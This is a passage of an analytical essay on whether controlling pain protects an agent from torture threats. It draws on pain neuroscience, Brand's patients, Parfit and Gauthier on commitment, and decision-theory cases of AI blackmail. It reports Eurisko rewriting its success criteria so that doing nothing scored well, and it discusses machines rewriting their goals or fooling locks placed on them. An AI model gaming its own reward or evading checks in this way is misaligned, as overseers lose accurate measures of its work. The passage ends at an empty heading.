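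The same group then tried suggestions about the intensity of pain. *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* reports that these changed activity in the somatosensory cortex. They also changed how unpleasant the pain was, presumably because weaker pain bothers people less. So suggestion can change the unpleasantness of pain without changing its intensity, but changing the intensity seems to change the unpleasantness too.

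This is good evidence that a healthy brain can reduce suffering without blocking sensation, but weaker evidence that most people could do so. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* notes that the 1997 study had eight participants, all highly responsive to hypnosis. De Pascalis, Varriale and Cacace (2015), in *Pain Modulation in Waking and Hypnosis in Women*, compared women who responded strongly to hypnosis with women who responded weakly. The weak responders gave similar pain ratings whether the suggestion was for less pain or for more. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, the change in pain was proportional to each person's suggestibility.

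The participants were also only partly in control, because an experimenter made the suggestions and could use the same method to make the pain worse. The group's related experiments used water at 45 to 47.5°C for one minute at a time. After a suggestion, activity rose across much of the frontal lobes, which Rainville's group tentatively attributed to participants actively reinterpreting what they felt. If so, the relief takes mental effort that an exhausted prisoner may not be able to keep up.

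Meditators can try to reduce their own pain without a hypnotist. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, a systematic review, describes a 2013 experiment in which Lutz and colleagues applied heat of up to 49°C to the wrists of 14 long-term meditators and 14 novices. Both groups rated the heat as equally intense, but the meditators found it less unpleasant.

Brain scans from the experiment suggest that the meditators weren't shutting the pain out. During the heat, they showed more activity than the novices in a network that responds to important events. Before the heat, they showed less activity in regions linked to anxiety, and in one of these regions, activity was lower in people who had meditated more over their lifetimes (a correlation of −0.63). The meditators seem to have dreaded the pain less than the novices did and attended to it at least as much.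 Less dread could be useful against a threat, since the target has to decide whether to comply before any pain arrives, but a calm person can still see that several hours of torture would be very bad.

People who are naturally less troubled by pain may also be more likely to keep meditating, so comparing experts with novices can't show that the practice made the difference. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* describes a trial by Zeidan and colleagues that dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 75 healthy people who had never meditated to four groups. One group learned mindfulness in four 20-minute sessions. Another did breathing exercises they wrongly believed were mindfulness, a third used a cream they wrongly believed was an anaesthetic, and the fourth listened to a book.

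Expecting relief can itself reduce pain, so the trial compared real meditation with fake meditation and a fake cream. Zeidan's group reported that real meditation reduced pain more than either one, which suggests that a person can learn some useful control over pain in less than a week. But the trial used short periods of heat, and the meditators still felt pain.

### Learning to control brain activity

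If suffering depends on activity in particular parts of the brain, people might learn to control that activity directly. In *Control over brain activation and pain learned by using real-time functional MRI*, deCharms, Maeda and colleagues (2005) had participants practise changing activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex while receiving continuous feedback from a brain scanner. They reported that people could learn to control both the activity and their pain.

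The training took a single session. *Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, another systematic review, gives the size of each group. Eight healthy people received real feedback, and 28 others, in four groups, went through similar training without it. Some of the 28 saw another person's brain activity, or activity from a different part of their own brain. Eight patients with chronic pain also received real feedback, and four more patients learned to control other bodily responses instead.

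These comparisons were sensible, but the groups were small. In *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia*, Guan, Ma and colleagues (2015) treated the earlier work as a pilot study that needed repeating under stricter conditions.

*Cortical networks underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI* describes a later experiment that raises a more serious problem. People learned to raise and lower activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula during painful stimulation, some much better than others, but their pain ratings did not change. This fits Roger's case. Activity in these regions often rises and falls with suffering, but a person can change the activity, or lose the regions altogether, and still suffer.

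The same caution applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic first released in 2025, tested whether instructions or incentives could change what a model represented internally. Researchers told models to think about a particular word, or not to, while writing something unrelated, and then measured how strongly the word was present in the models' internal activity. The models had some control over this, though the researchers noted that such control might not require any awareness of their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines whether models can accurately report changes that researchers make to their internal states, but a system that can report a state may be unable to alter it. Neither study was about pain, and nobody has shown that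 these models feel any, so control over representations in these experiments is not evidence of control over felt pain.

### Training oneself to override pain

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky discussed more ordinary methods in *Overriding Pain*. People distract themselves, rub the sore place, or pinch themselves somewhere else. Some find a meaning in their pain that makes it easier to bear. Minsky thought a second disturbance might help by making it harder for the brain to settle on either one, but he admitted that theories of this were incomplete.

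His most relevant example is G. Gordon Liddy, who later helped plan the Watergate burglary. Liddy trained himself to overcome pain by burning his left arm, first with cigarettes and then with matches and candles. Years later he told a woman named Sherry Stevens that nobody could ever force him to disclose anything. He asked her to hold out a lit lighter, put his hand in the flame and kept it there until she smelled burning flesh and pulled the lighter away.

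Liddy claimed almost exactly what the argument about pain control depends on, and he did have a kind of voluntary control. But he had trained himself not to act on pain, which is different from not feeling it. If he suffered as much as anyone else would, the harm still counted as 100 for him, and he had only become better at refusing. He had also chosen the time, the method and the part of his body. He could have taken his hand away whenever he liked, and the demonstration ended when Stevens lost her nerve and pulled the lighter away, which a captor who wanted information wouldn't have done.

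Minsky also explained why such methods tend to fail when people most need them. Paying attention to a pain usually makes it feel worse, so thinking about something else helps. But severe pain takes over a person's attention, and if it lasts long enough, every attempt to escape it can fail. Hypnosis and meditation also depend on attention, so they may have the same weakness.

### When somebody else controls the pain

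Researchers can't ethically do to volunteers what a torturer does to a prisoner. Volunteers know that the pain will be brief and won't seriously injure them, and they can usually stop it. Even Roger was told that he could take his hand out of the water if the pain became intolerable. Since expectation affects pain, knowing that they are safe probably makes the pain easier for volunteers to control. A prisoner doesn't know when the pain will end, and the torturer can change methods when one isn't working.

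People might also be able to reduce their own pain more than the laboratory results suggest. Volunteers have little reason to try as hard as a prisoner would, and real danger sometimes suppresses pain in a way that a hot probe doesn't. But stories of soldiers who fought on with serious wounds are about people busy with something urgent, so they are weaker evidence of what a restrained prisoner could do.

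Chronic pain is a better guide to whether control can last. People who have been in pain for years have had both time and reason to look for a way to turn it off. Minsky observed that many never get relief by either mental or medical means. Chronic pain differs from the pain of a fresh injury, so this doesn't prove that a prisoner couldn't turn off pain for a few hours. But it suggests that people have no general ability to stop severe pain at will.

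The methods that people do have would give them only limited protection. Suppose a technique halves the suffering in the running example, which is probably generous for severe pain. The target would then lose 35 in suffering and 30 in lasting damage, or 65 in total. It does better to comply when

65*p* > 20, that is, when *p* > 20/65, or about 31 per cent.

The cut-off was 20 per cent with no control over pain and 67 per cent with a perfect switch, so halving the suffering gives the target less than a quarter of the improvement that a perfect switch gives.

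A threatener can also cancel that improvement by threatening something worse. If it threatens twice as much suffering, 140 instead of 70, the technique reduces this to 70, and the cut-off returns to 20 per cent. The threatener might lose more than 10 by carrying out the larger threat, but the extra loss may be very small if it only has to keep someone in pain for twice as long. This wouldn't work on a target with a perfect switch, who would feel no pain however severe the threat.

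A technique might instead either work perfectly or fail and leave the target to suffer in full. If the chance of failure is *f* and the threatener is certain to carry out the threat, the expected loss from refusing is 30 + 70*f*.

| Chance that the technique fails | Expected loss if harm follows | Chance of harm above which to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 67% |
| 10% | 37 | 54% |
| 50% | 65 | 31% |
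| 100% | 100 | 20% |

Even a fairly unreliable technique is worth having, and one that works nine times out of ten gives most of the protection of a perfect switch. But the target has to estimate *f* before deciding whether to refuse. Someone who has practised with candles, or for a few minutes at a time in a laboratory, has little evidence about how long the skill would last under torture.

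## What an off switch for pain would cost, and who could reach it

Even a pain switch that never failed would protect an agent from threats only if the agent could live with the consequences of using it and still controlled it when threatened. People who cannot feel pain give some idea of what life is like with pain always switched off.

### Growing up without pain

Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients, describes a girl called Tanya who had never been able to feel pain (Brand and Yancey, 1993, *The Gift Nobody Wants*). When she burned herself or bit a finger, she felt only a tingling, which she rather enjoyed. As a toddler she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. Her parents couldn't discipline her, because she laughed at spankings and threats, but she could easily coerce them by lifting a finger to her teeth and pretending to bite.

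Threats of pain did not work on Tanya, and her own threats worked because her parents cared more about her fingers than she did. But by the age of eleven she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. She had kept walking on damaged joints because she felt no pain to make her limp, and no one who threatened her had caused these injuries.

Older people can take more care, but that may not be enough. At McGill University, Brand learned about a student named Jane who couldn't feel pain. When her car slid into a ditch, she tried to lift one of the wheels, heard a crack, and drove to the hospital with a broken back. She later tore off her plaster cast because it made her hot. The bones healed badly, and one day they cut through her spinal cord as she bent over. She died at twenty of a urinary infection whose warning signs she couldn't feel.

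According to a psychology textbook from Lumen Learning, most people with one condition that impairs the sense of pain have damaged joints and often break bones in their hands and feet, and some need wheelchairs before puberty. The economist John Kay says that people born without pain rarely reach adulthood, though he gives no source. Doctors are more likely to write about patients who have hurt themselves badly, so the danger may be smaller than published cases suggest.

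Much of the damage comes from everyday activity. Brand's team found that a pressure of one pound per square inch can injure skin if it lasts for hours. People who feel pain shift in their seats before this happens, often without noticing. When a therapist at Carville ran eight miles, he unconsciously changed his stride, which moved the pressure to different parts of his foot. Leprosy patients never changed their stride, even on shorter runs, so the pressure stayed on the same parts of their feet.

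An agent that felt no pain would therefore have to check itself constantly. This can work quite well. Staff at Carville treated injuries early and taught patients to look after their hands and feet, which required constant attention. Surgeons there carried out 27 amputations in the six years before this campaign and none in the next few years.

In the running example, a perfect switch saves the target at most 70 per threat. Suppose an agent living without pain loses 7 a year to checks and unnoticed injuries. Keeping pain switched off is then worthwhile only if the agent expects more than roughly one such threat every ten years, and few people are threatened with torture that often.

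### Brand's artificial pain system

Brand tried to give his patients a substitute for the pain they could no longer feel. The National Institutes of Health had received proposals to abolish pain but never one to create it, and agreed to fund the work. Engineers at Louisiana State University built pressure and temperature sensors smaller than a shirt button, and Brand's team fitted them into gloves and socks. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the device too, because it would warn them of danger without hurting.

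The team struggled to decide when the sensors should go off. They already knew that the worst injuries came from ordinary pressures repeated thousands of times, which a simple threshold would miss. Living flesh also becomes more sensitive after an injury, and the sensors could not copy this. Each sensor cost about $450 and wore out after a few hundred uses, and a patient could ruin a $2,000 sock on a long walk. The sensors also gave false alarms.

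The patients' reactions were a bigger problem. The first version had something like a hearing aid, which hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise when the danger was real. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the noise, assume that the glove was wrong again, and keep turning. Flashing lights worked no better. The team then tried electric shocks to the armpit, because leprosy usually spares feeling there. Some volunteers dropped out. Others stayed but resented the shocks, which felt like punishment for breaking rules and had no obvious connection with their hands.

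Brand knew the project had failed when he watched Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, working on a motorcycle. Charles was trying to loosen a rusted bolt, and when he pushed harder on the wrench, the shock made him jerk backwards. He thought for a moment, reached under his armpit and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. The project had taken five years and cost more than a million dollars. Brand concluded that no such system could work if it left patients free to choose.

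This is one surgeon's recollection of a small project with unreliable equipment. People who have heard many false alarms also have good reason to ignore the next one. But Charles had felt a real shock and knew what it meant, and he still thought the bolt mattered more. Kay concludes, paradoxically, that people are worse off if they can reach the off switch for their pain than if they can't.

Charles also did what an agent should do according to the argument about pain control. If someone had tried to use the shocks to extort money from him, he could have pulled out the wire and refused. But being able to pull it out also made him worse at protecting his hand.

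### Why pain resists the will

Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, explain why so much pain seems unnecessary by comparing the body to a smoke detector. A good detector goes off far more often than there are fires, because a missed fire can be much worse than a false alarm. Similarly, pain usually does an animal much less harm than the injury it might prevent, so natural selection has favoured bodies that hurt too readily. This helps explain why people can often take painkillers safely.

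It also explains why a switch would be tempting. Suppose that each pain does 1 unit of harm, an injury does 50, and only one pain in twenty warns of an injury the person could avoid. Over twenty pains, someone who heeds them all suffers 20 units of harm, while someone who switches them all off suffers 50. The second person makes the right choice nineteen times out of twenty but still ends up 30 units worse off. Something similar may happen in osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. Nesse and Schulkin report that patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints, which then deteriorate faster.

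An agent that could tell which pains were false alarms would avoid this mistake. The smoke detector principle is therefore a weaker reason to keep the switch from well-informed agents than from ignorant or hasty ones.

Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, offer a different explanation, which starts by asking why pain has to hurt at all. They point out that a reflex can pull a hand off a stove without any suffering, and that a brain could just record that stoves are to be avoided. They argue that pain is a penalty that keeps signals inside the brain reliable, and compare it to the energy chicks use when begging a parent for food. If begging took no energy, every chick could beg as loudly as possible, and the parent could not tell which was hungriest. Because it does take energy, a chick gains by begging hard only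 when it really needs the food.

Kolodny and colleagues suggest that processes in the brain bid for control of behaviour, and that pain reflects the cost of bidding. If they are right, an agent that could cancel this cost at will might find it harder to tell an urgent need from a trivial one. Brand's simpler view was that pain had to be unpleasant because people would otherwise ignore it.

The bidding theory is only a hypothesis. In *Evolution of Pain*, the philosopher Colin McGinn is not convinced that anyone has explained why animals need pain. He thinks it could be an evolutionary accident and that robots could manage without it. A reader of his website replied that people know junk food is bad for them and eat it anyway, so knowing about damage might not be enough to make them avoid it. The experience of Brand's patients supports the reader's point, at least in humans.

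### Whether a designed agent could do better

In *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) proposes a brain implant that would let people turn down the unpleasantness of pain while still noticing the damage. He accepts that this would be dangerous for young children and animals, but says an adult who has been stung by one wasp knows enough to run from the swarm without needing to feel the burning pain. He expects designers could build machines that reason about damage from the start and have little or no experience of pain.

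Goertzel's implant would leave its user better informed than Brand's patients, who had lost the natural signal and had to rely on a faulty glove. But Charles was an adult who understood the danger, so Goertzel may be too optimistic about how people act on such knowledge, though a machine might act on it better.

An agent could reduce the cost by feeling pain in everyday life and turning it off only when somebody tried to extort something from it. In the example, it would keep the full saving of 70 and avoid most of the yearly cost of 7. But it might also use the switch when there was no threat, such as whenever a bolt was stuck. The philosopher Peter Suber's *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002) argues that machines able to rewrite their own code would use this power to serve whichever desire was stronger. A machine that wanted relief more than it wanted to be careful would therefore turn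 off its pain.

Suber mentions ways to limit the damage. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens, and a machine could make a change that automatically expires after a set time. Against a captor, though, these precautions create new weaknesses. If pain returns automatically after an hour, the captor can wait. If a friend keeps the switch locked until the agent is in danger, the captor can keep the friend away or threaten the friend instead. An automatic lock would need to recognise a threat, and an agent that wanted relief might learn to fool it.

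Goertzel's other idea, a damage signal that doesn't hurt, would make an off switch unnecessary. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), which describes a theoretical model of a conscious machine, distinguishes knowing about pain from suffering it, and says that suffering motivates a response. In a machine, something else could provide that motivation. Kolodny and colleagues note that a self-driving car could learn to avoid danger because its designers made it value doing so, apparently without needing feelings.

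Whatever makes an agent take care of itself also gives other people a way to influence it, so the amount a threatener could extort from such an agent would depend on how strongly its designers made it respond to the signal. Suppose they gave the signal as much weight as the damage it indicates, which is 30 in the running example. The agent would look after itself properly, and nobody could extort more than 30 by threatening to burn it. If the designers worried that it would be careless and added another 40, a threatener could extort up to 70, even though the agent felt nothing.

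A painless agent might also learn more slowly. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, cite simulations suggesting that a mixture of good and bad feelings motivates agents better than good feelings alone. They ask whether an agent that could opt out of bad feelings would fail to learn quickly from its mistakes. They propose training conscious machines to identify with bare awareness, as some Buddhist meditators try to do, instead of with a self that things happen to. Bad experiences would still guide such a machine without making it suffer. Nobody knows how to build this, and the proposal depends on disputed theories of consciousness. If it worked, the machine would still try to avoid damage, so a threat of damage could still influence it.

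### Agents that reward themselves

An agent that can turn off its pain may also be able to turn on its pleasure. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* discusses this problem as wireheading, or triggering a reward directly instead of doing what would normally earn it. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their brains. They pressed it without rest, ignored food and water, and died early. They would even cross an electrified grid to reach the lever.

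These rats were hard to deter with pain, but anyone who controlled the lever had great power over them. Wireheading therefore leaves an agent vulnerable to threats, because it replaces the many things a threatener could attack with one that matters enormously to the agent.

Something like this happened in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries and revise its own rules. It changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, then did nothing all night and so made no errors. An agent that treats the absence of pain as success could take the same shortcut by keeping its pain switched off. Lenat solved the problem by moving the code that measured success to where Eurisko couldn't change it.

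Living things may make the same mistake because feelings are only a rough guide to what is good for them. *The value of consciousness* argues that feelings evolved to signal approximately how good or bad a situation is for an animal's survival and reproduction, and that the animal need not understand why. On this view, according to a summary in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, animals then began to pursue the feelings for their own sake, sometimes in ways that harmed their chances of survival.

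The usual reply is that a sensible agent cares about the world and not only about its own signals. Someone who wants a working hand has a reason to find out when it is burning, so they might turn off the unpleasantness of pain but would keep the information. Yampolskiy reports that researchers expected machines with goals about the world to resist wireheading better, but in 2014 he still considered the problem unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines.

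This is a good reply to the worry about wireheading, but it doesn't fully answer Brand. Charles also cared about something in the world, namely getting the bolt loose. How much an agent protects its body depends on how much it values its body compared with its other goals. And someone can still threaten whatever such an agent cares about, as with the paperclip machine.

### When the captor reaches the switch

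The third premise of the argument about pain control was that the agent would still have its switch when the threatener carried out the threat. That may be the hardest condition to meet, because torturers usually control their victims' bodies. A captor could take away a drug, remove the battery from an implant or disconnect Charles's wire. If the agent is a computer program, anyone who controls the computer may be able to change its code.

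Suber says that a machine able to rewrite itself could come closer than people do to the Stoic ideal of knowing exactly what is and isn't within its control. But if someone else can rewrite the machine too, it might control much less than it thinks. Epictetus thought that not even Zeus could control his will, but a programmer with full access could change a machine's will without threatening it.

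Threats therefore matter most when the captor has only partial access to the machine. Suber argues that people will learn to manipulate parts of the brain before they understand how it works, and that the same will be true of machines and their own code. A captor might likewise learn to disable a machine's off switch for pain long before learning how to make the machine willing to obey.

If the captor merely disables the switch, the agent is back where it would have been without one, and loses 100. But a mechanism that can turn pain down may also be able to turn it up. Suppose that a captor who gained control could make the suffering ten times worse, 700 instead of 70, and that the chance of this happening is *c*. If the agent refuses and the threatener is certain to carry out the threat, the agent's expected loss is

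30 + 700*c*, which is more than 100 when *c* is above one in ten.

Above that level, the agent would have been safer with ordinary pain and no switch. The captor could also offer to hand back control of the switch in return for obedience.

Taking the switch away might harm the agent even if the pain stayed the same. Agarwal and Edelman adopt the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account of suffering as a state that people would not be in if they had any choice. On that account, an agent that feels pain but can stop it at any moment isn't suffering, but it would start to suffer if it lost the switch.

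The agent could try to lock the switch so that nobody else could use it, but then nobody could help a user who has turned off all pain by mistake and is walking on a broken ankle. If a doctor or manufacturer can override an implant for the user's own good, a captor can try to bribe, deceive or threaten whoever controls the override. Lenat's solution for Eurisko had a similar weakness, because it moved the code out of the program's reach but left it within Lenat's.

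An agent with no capacity for pain has no switch for a captor to find, so nobody could have tortured Tanya by turning her pain back on. Lacking that capacity does a human terrible harm, but a machine that handled damage well without feeling it might lose very little. Even then, the machine would be protected only as long as nobody who controlled its hardware could add the capacity for pain.

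## Whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made

If a captor can take over an agent's pain switch, the agent may do better to rely on a firm commitment to refuse. Threateners who always punish refusals have no reason to threaten an agent they know will refuse, but one may misjudge the agent, bind itself to punish and make the threat anyway. In the running example, the agent will then lose 100 if it refuses and 20 if it gives in.

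Refusing may be worthwhile for the sake of the target's reputation if other threateners are watching. The puzzle is hardest when nobody else will ever know and the target will never face another threat, because giving in then looks like the only sensible choice. But a target that would give in was never really committed, and any threatener who could see that would have threatened it long ago. If the commitment fails to prevent a threat, keeping it leaves the target worse off by 80.

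### The robber and the coconut

Derek Parfit argued in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, and gave two examples.

In what Parfit called Schelling's Case, a robber tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to make it harder for the police to catch him. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a while. Threats will then have no effect on him, so the robber will gain nothing by hurting the children. The man will also be unable to call the police, which gives the robber less reason to kill anyone. Parfit thought it would be rational to take the drug.

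While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so these acts aren't needed to convince the robber that threats won't work. They are harmful side effects of a useful state, and Parfit saw no reason to call them rational.

The other example, Your Fatal Threat, involves two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out threats whatever the cost, and keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other a slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This should end the threats, since the threat-fulfiller can see that they will fail. But in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both to pieces unless the other hands over a coconut.

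Parfit thought that the threat-ignorer had been right to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but had then been unlucky, and that dying for a coconut would be irrational. The target in the running example is in the same position, though it has less to lose.

### Gauthier's principles

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit us. He argued that it is in our interests to be trustworthy, because people exclude cheats from useful agreements. He also argued that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to ignoring threats. He set out three principles that Gauthier might rely on and objected to each.

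According to principle A, it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed it would make our lives go better. The threat-ignorer on the island had good reason to believe this, so principle A implies that it is rational to die rather than give up the coconut. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

He later moved to principle B, which requires that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. The threat-ignorer learns from the fatal threat that it didn't, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago, perhaps by stopping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it was therefore good for him overall, and principle B again implies that it is rational to ignore the threat and die. To rule out the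 reply that death is better than slavery, Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the threat-ignorer will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Parfit could see some appeal in staying loyal to a disposition to keep promises after benefiting from it, but he saw no reason to die for a disposition just because it had once been useful.

Principle C makes it rational to act on a disposition only if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. This saves the threat-ignorer, but it no longer supports refusing, because once a threatener who is certain to punish has made its threat, being a refuser is making the target's life worse. In Schelling's Case, however, the drugged state is still protecting the family, so principle C makes it rational for the man to beat his children. Gauthier would also have to give up his original conclusion about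 promises, because someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do it.

Perhaps the threat-ignorer can't bring himself to hand over the coconut. Parfit replied that this might excuse him from some kinds of criticism but wouldn't make his death rational.

Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Lewis had said that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but irrational to do so once the attack had come. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit sided with Lewis, because the policy works through the intention and doesn't need the act. Similarly, threateners in the running example stay away because they believe the target will refuse. A refusal that nobody else will hear of deters no one.

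Gauthier also argued that we would be better off if we believed such acts were rational. Parfit replied that a belief can be useful and false. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false.

Parfit and Gauthier both thought that an agent should become a refuser if that would be best for it on the whole. They disagreed only about whether it is rational to carry out a refusal that the agent knows will be worse for it. Gauthier claimed that people who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to intend it. Parfit replied that they could sometimes use drugs or hypnosis to form the intention, but he allowed that a person who thought the act rational might be able simply to decide to do it. A target that agrees with Parfit may therefore need some device to hold it to its refusal,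 and a threatener who sees no such device will expect it to give in.

### Gauthier's later test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) proposed a stricter test, under which keeping a commitment is rational only if the agent expects to end up better off than if it had made no commitment.

Gauthier imagined a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest next week and promises to help the neighbour a week later. By then the farmer will have sold his farm and be about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by keeping his word. Gauthier concluded that he should still help, because even after helping he will be better off than if he had made no promise and had harvested alone.

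Threats usually fail this test. Suppose the farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour keeps helping, and the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer carries out his threat, he will have no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. Likewise, the threatener in the running example ends up at −10 if it punishes a refusal, but would have been at 0 if it had made no threat. Gauthier accepted that his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence had gone too far.

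A single commitment to refuse also fails the test. A target that keeps its commitment loses 100, but without the commitment it would have given in and lost 20.

Gauthier's test for policies was easier to pass. He thought an agent should follow its policy, even at a loss, if it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices may pass this test even when it loses money by retaliating. A policy of refusing threats may pass too. Suppose that, without its policy, the target would have faced ten threats in its life and given in to them all, losing 200 in total. With the policy it faces only one, made by mistake, and loses 100 by refusing. It is still 100 better off than without the policy, so by Gauthier's test it should refuse.

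The policy breaks even if the target would otherwise have faced five threats. If the target had a perfect pain switch and lost only 30 by refusing, the policy would pass the test even at two threats.

Parfit's objection to principle B still seems to apply. The target has already avoided the other nine threats, and giving in now would not bring them back.

Gauthier also argued that no rational policy could include an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring disaster on the agent making it if it failed, because the disaster would outweigh everything the agent had gained from the policy. The same limit should apply to a policy of refusing threats, and a threatener could exploit it. If the policy has saved the target 200, the target will abandon it when faced with a credible threat of losing 300.

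MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argued that Gauthier's approach undermines itself. A commitment is useful because of its effect on other people. Once it has had that effect, the agent would do better to drop it, and Gauthier's own standard would then favour doing so. Other people can foresee this, so they will not take the commitment seriously. A refuser has this problem as soon as a threat arrives, because from then on it would do better as an agent that gives in.

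MacIntosh also thought that the 1994 theory had conflicting implications. He discussed a leader who can deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would just add to the harm. The leader could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. Under the theory, she should do this because it would probably prevent the attack, but she should also avoid it because it would give her an irrational intention. MacIntosh added that avoiding such intentions protects her from an unlikely disaster but exposes her to a nearly certain one.

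### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh's solution was for the agent to change its desires. He argued that this is rational when having the new desires would better satisfy its current ones. A target could come to care so much about not giving in that it would rather suffer the threatened harm. When the threat came, it would most want to refuse, and it would no longer need a special theory of rationality to justify refusing. MacIntosh expected many philosophers to call this bad faith. The machine described by Miller and colleagues also changes its desires in this way when it rewrites its goals to deter blackmailers.

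An agent that can change its desires at will may change them back when the threat arrives. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, avoided this problem by imagining an agent that can make outcomes worse for itself but never better. For example, it might build a robot that gives it painful shocks if it ever pays a blackmailer. In the running example, the shocks must add more than 80 to the agent's loss from giving in, bringing the total above 100. When a threat comes, the agent can't remove the penalty, so refusing is the smaller loss, at exactly 100. It could still make refusing even worse, until giving in became the better choice, but it would then lose more than 100 either way.

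The robot would not deter an agent with a perfect pain switch, because the agent could pay the blackmailer and turn off the pain of the shocks, much as Brand's patient Charles disconnected a wire when he wanted to loosen a bolt. Being able to turn off pain makes refusing easier, but it also takes away one way of committing to refuse, so the agent would need to stake something other than its own comfort.

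### Three ways of deciding whether to pay

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached the same puzzle by asking how an artificial agent should make decisions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) described an AI system that has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher, known for honesty, obtains its code and can predict perfectly what it will do. He has a virus that would cause a market crash and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the AI has a day to stop it and can do so only by sending him $100 million. He is very cautious and will release it only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

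Suppose the AI follows causal decision theory, the standard account among philosophers. It chooses the act with the best consequences, given its situation. The virus is already out, and nothing the AI does now can change that. Paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresaw this, which is why he released the virus. A week earlier, the AI would have been willing to spend money on a way to bind itself to refuse.

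An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses a whole policy, a rule fixed in advance for how to act in each possible situation. It compares policies as if it had not yet seen which situation it is in. If its policy is to pay, the researcher will release the virus and the agent will lose $100 million, but if its policy is to refuse, he will not release it and the agent will lose nothing. The agent therefore adopts the second policy and refuses even if it sees that the virus is out. Soares and Fallenstein credited Gauthier's 1994 article with an earlier version of this idea.

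Choosing between policies isn't enough to protect an agent that counts only what its choice causes. Suppose that the researcher has a copy of the AI's original code, and that the AI can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If the AI follows causal decision theory, it won't rewrite itself to always refuse. It will reason that the researcher bases his prediction on the old code, which nothing it does now can change. If he predicts that it will pay, he will release the virus whether or not it rewrites itself, and it will then want to be able to pay. The researcher can work this out from the old code, so he releases the virus.

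To handle this case, the agent in updateless decision theory also treats its decision as the output of a procedure, and assumes that anyone who accurately works out what the procedure does will get the same output. If the agent decides to rewrite itself, the researcher will have predicted that from its old code and will leave the agent alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) built their theory around this in *Functional Decision Theory*. A causal decision theorist asks which physical act would cause the best outcome, whereas a functional decision theorist asks which output of the decision procedure would. They compared an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other.

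Suppose that the threatener in the running example is a perfect predictor who threatens only those it expects to give in. A functional decision theorist would reason, "If my procedure leads me to give in when someone threatens me, the threatener has predicted that, and I lose 20. If it leads me to refuse, the threatener has predicted that too and makes no threat, and I lose nothing." The agent therefore refuses. It reasons this way because it thinks it makes no sense to imagine deciding differently while an accurate prediction of the decision stays the same, not because it believes it can send a signal into the past.

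Whether an agent pays also depends on which connections between its acts and the world it takes into account. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news, which makes them vulnerable to a trick that involves no threat. Yudkowsky and Soares described a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying would be a sure sign that she has no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites.

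### How accurate the threatener has to be

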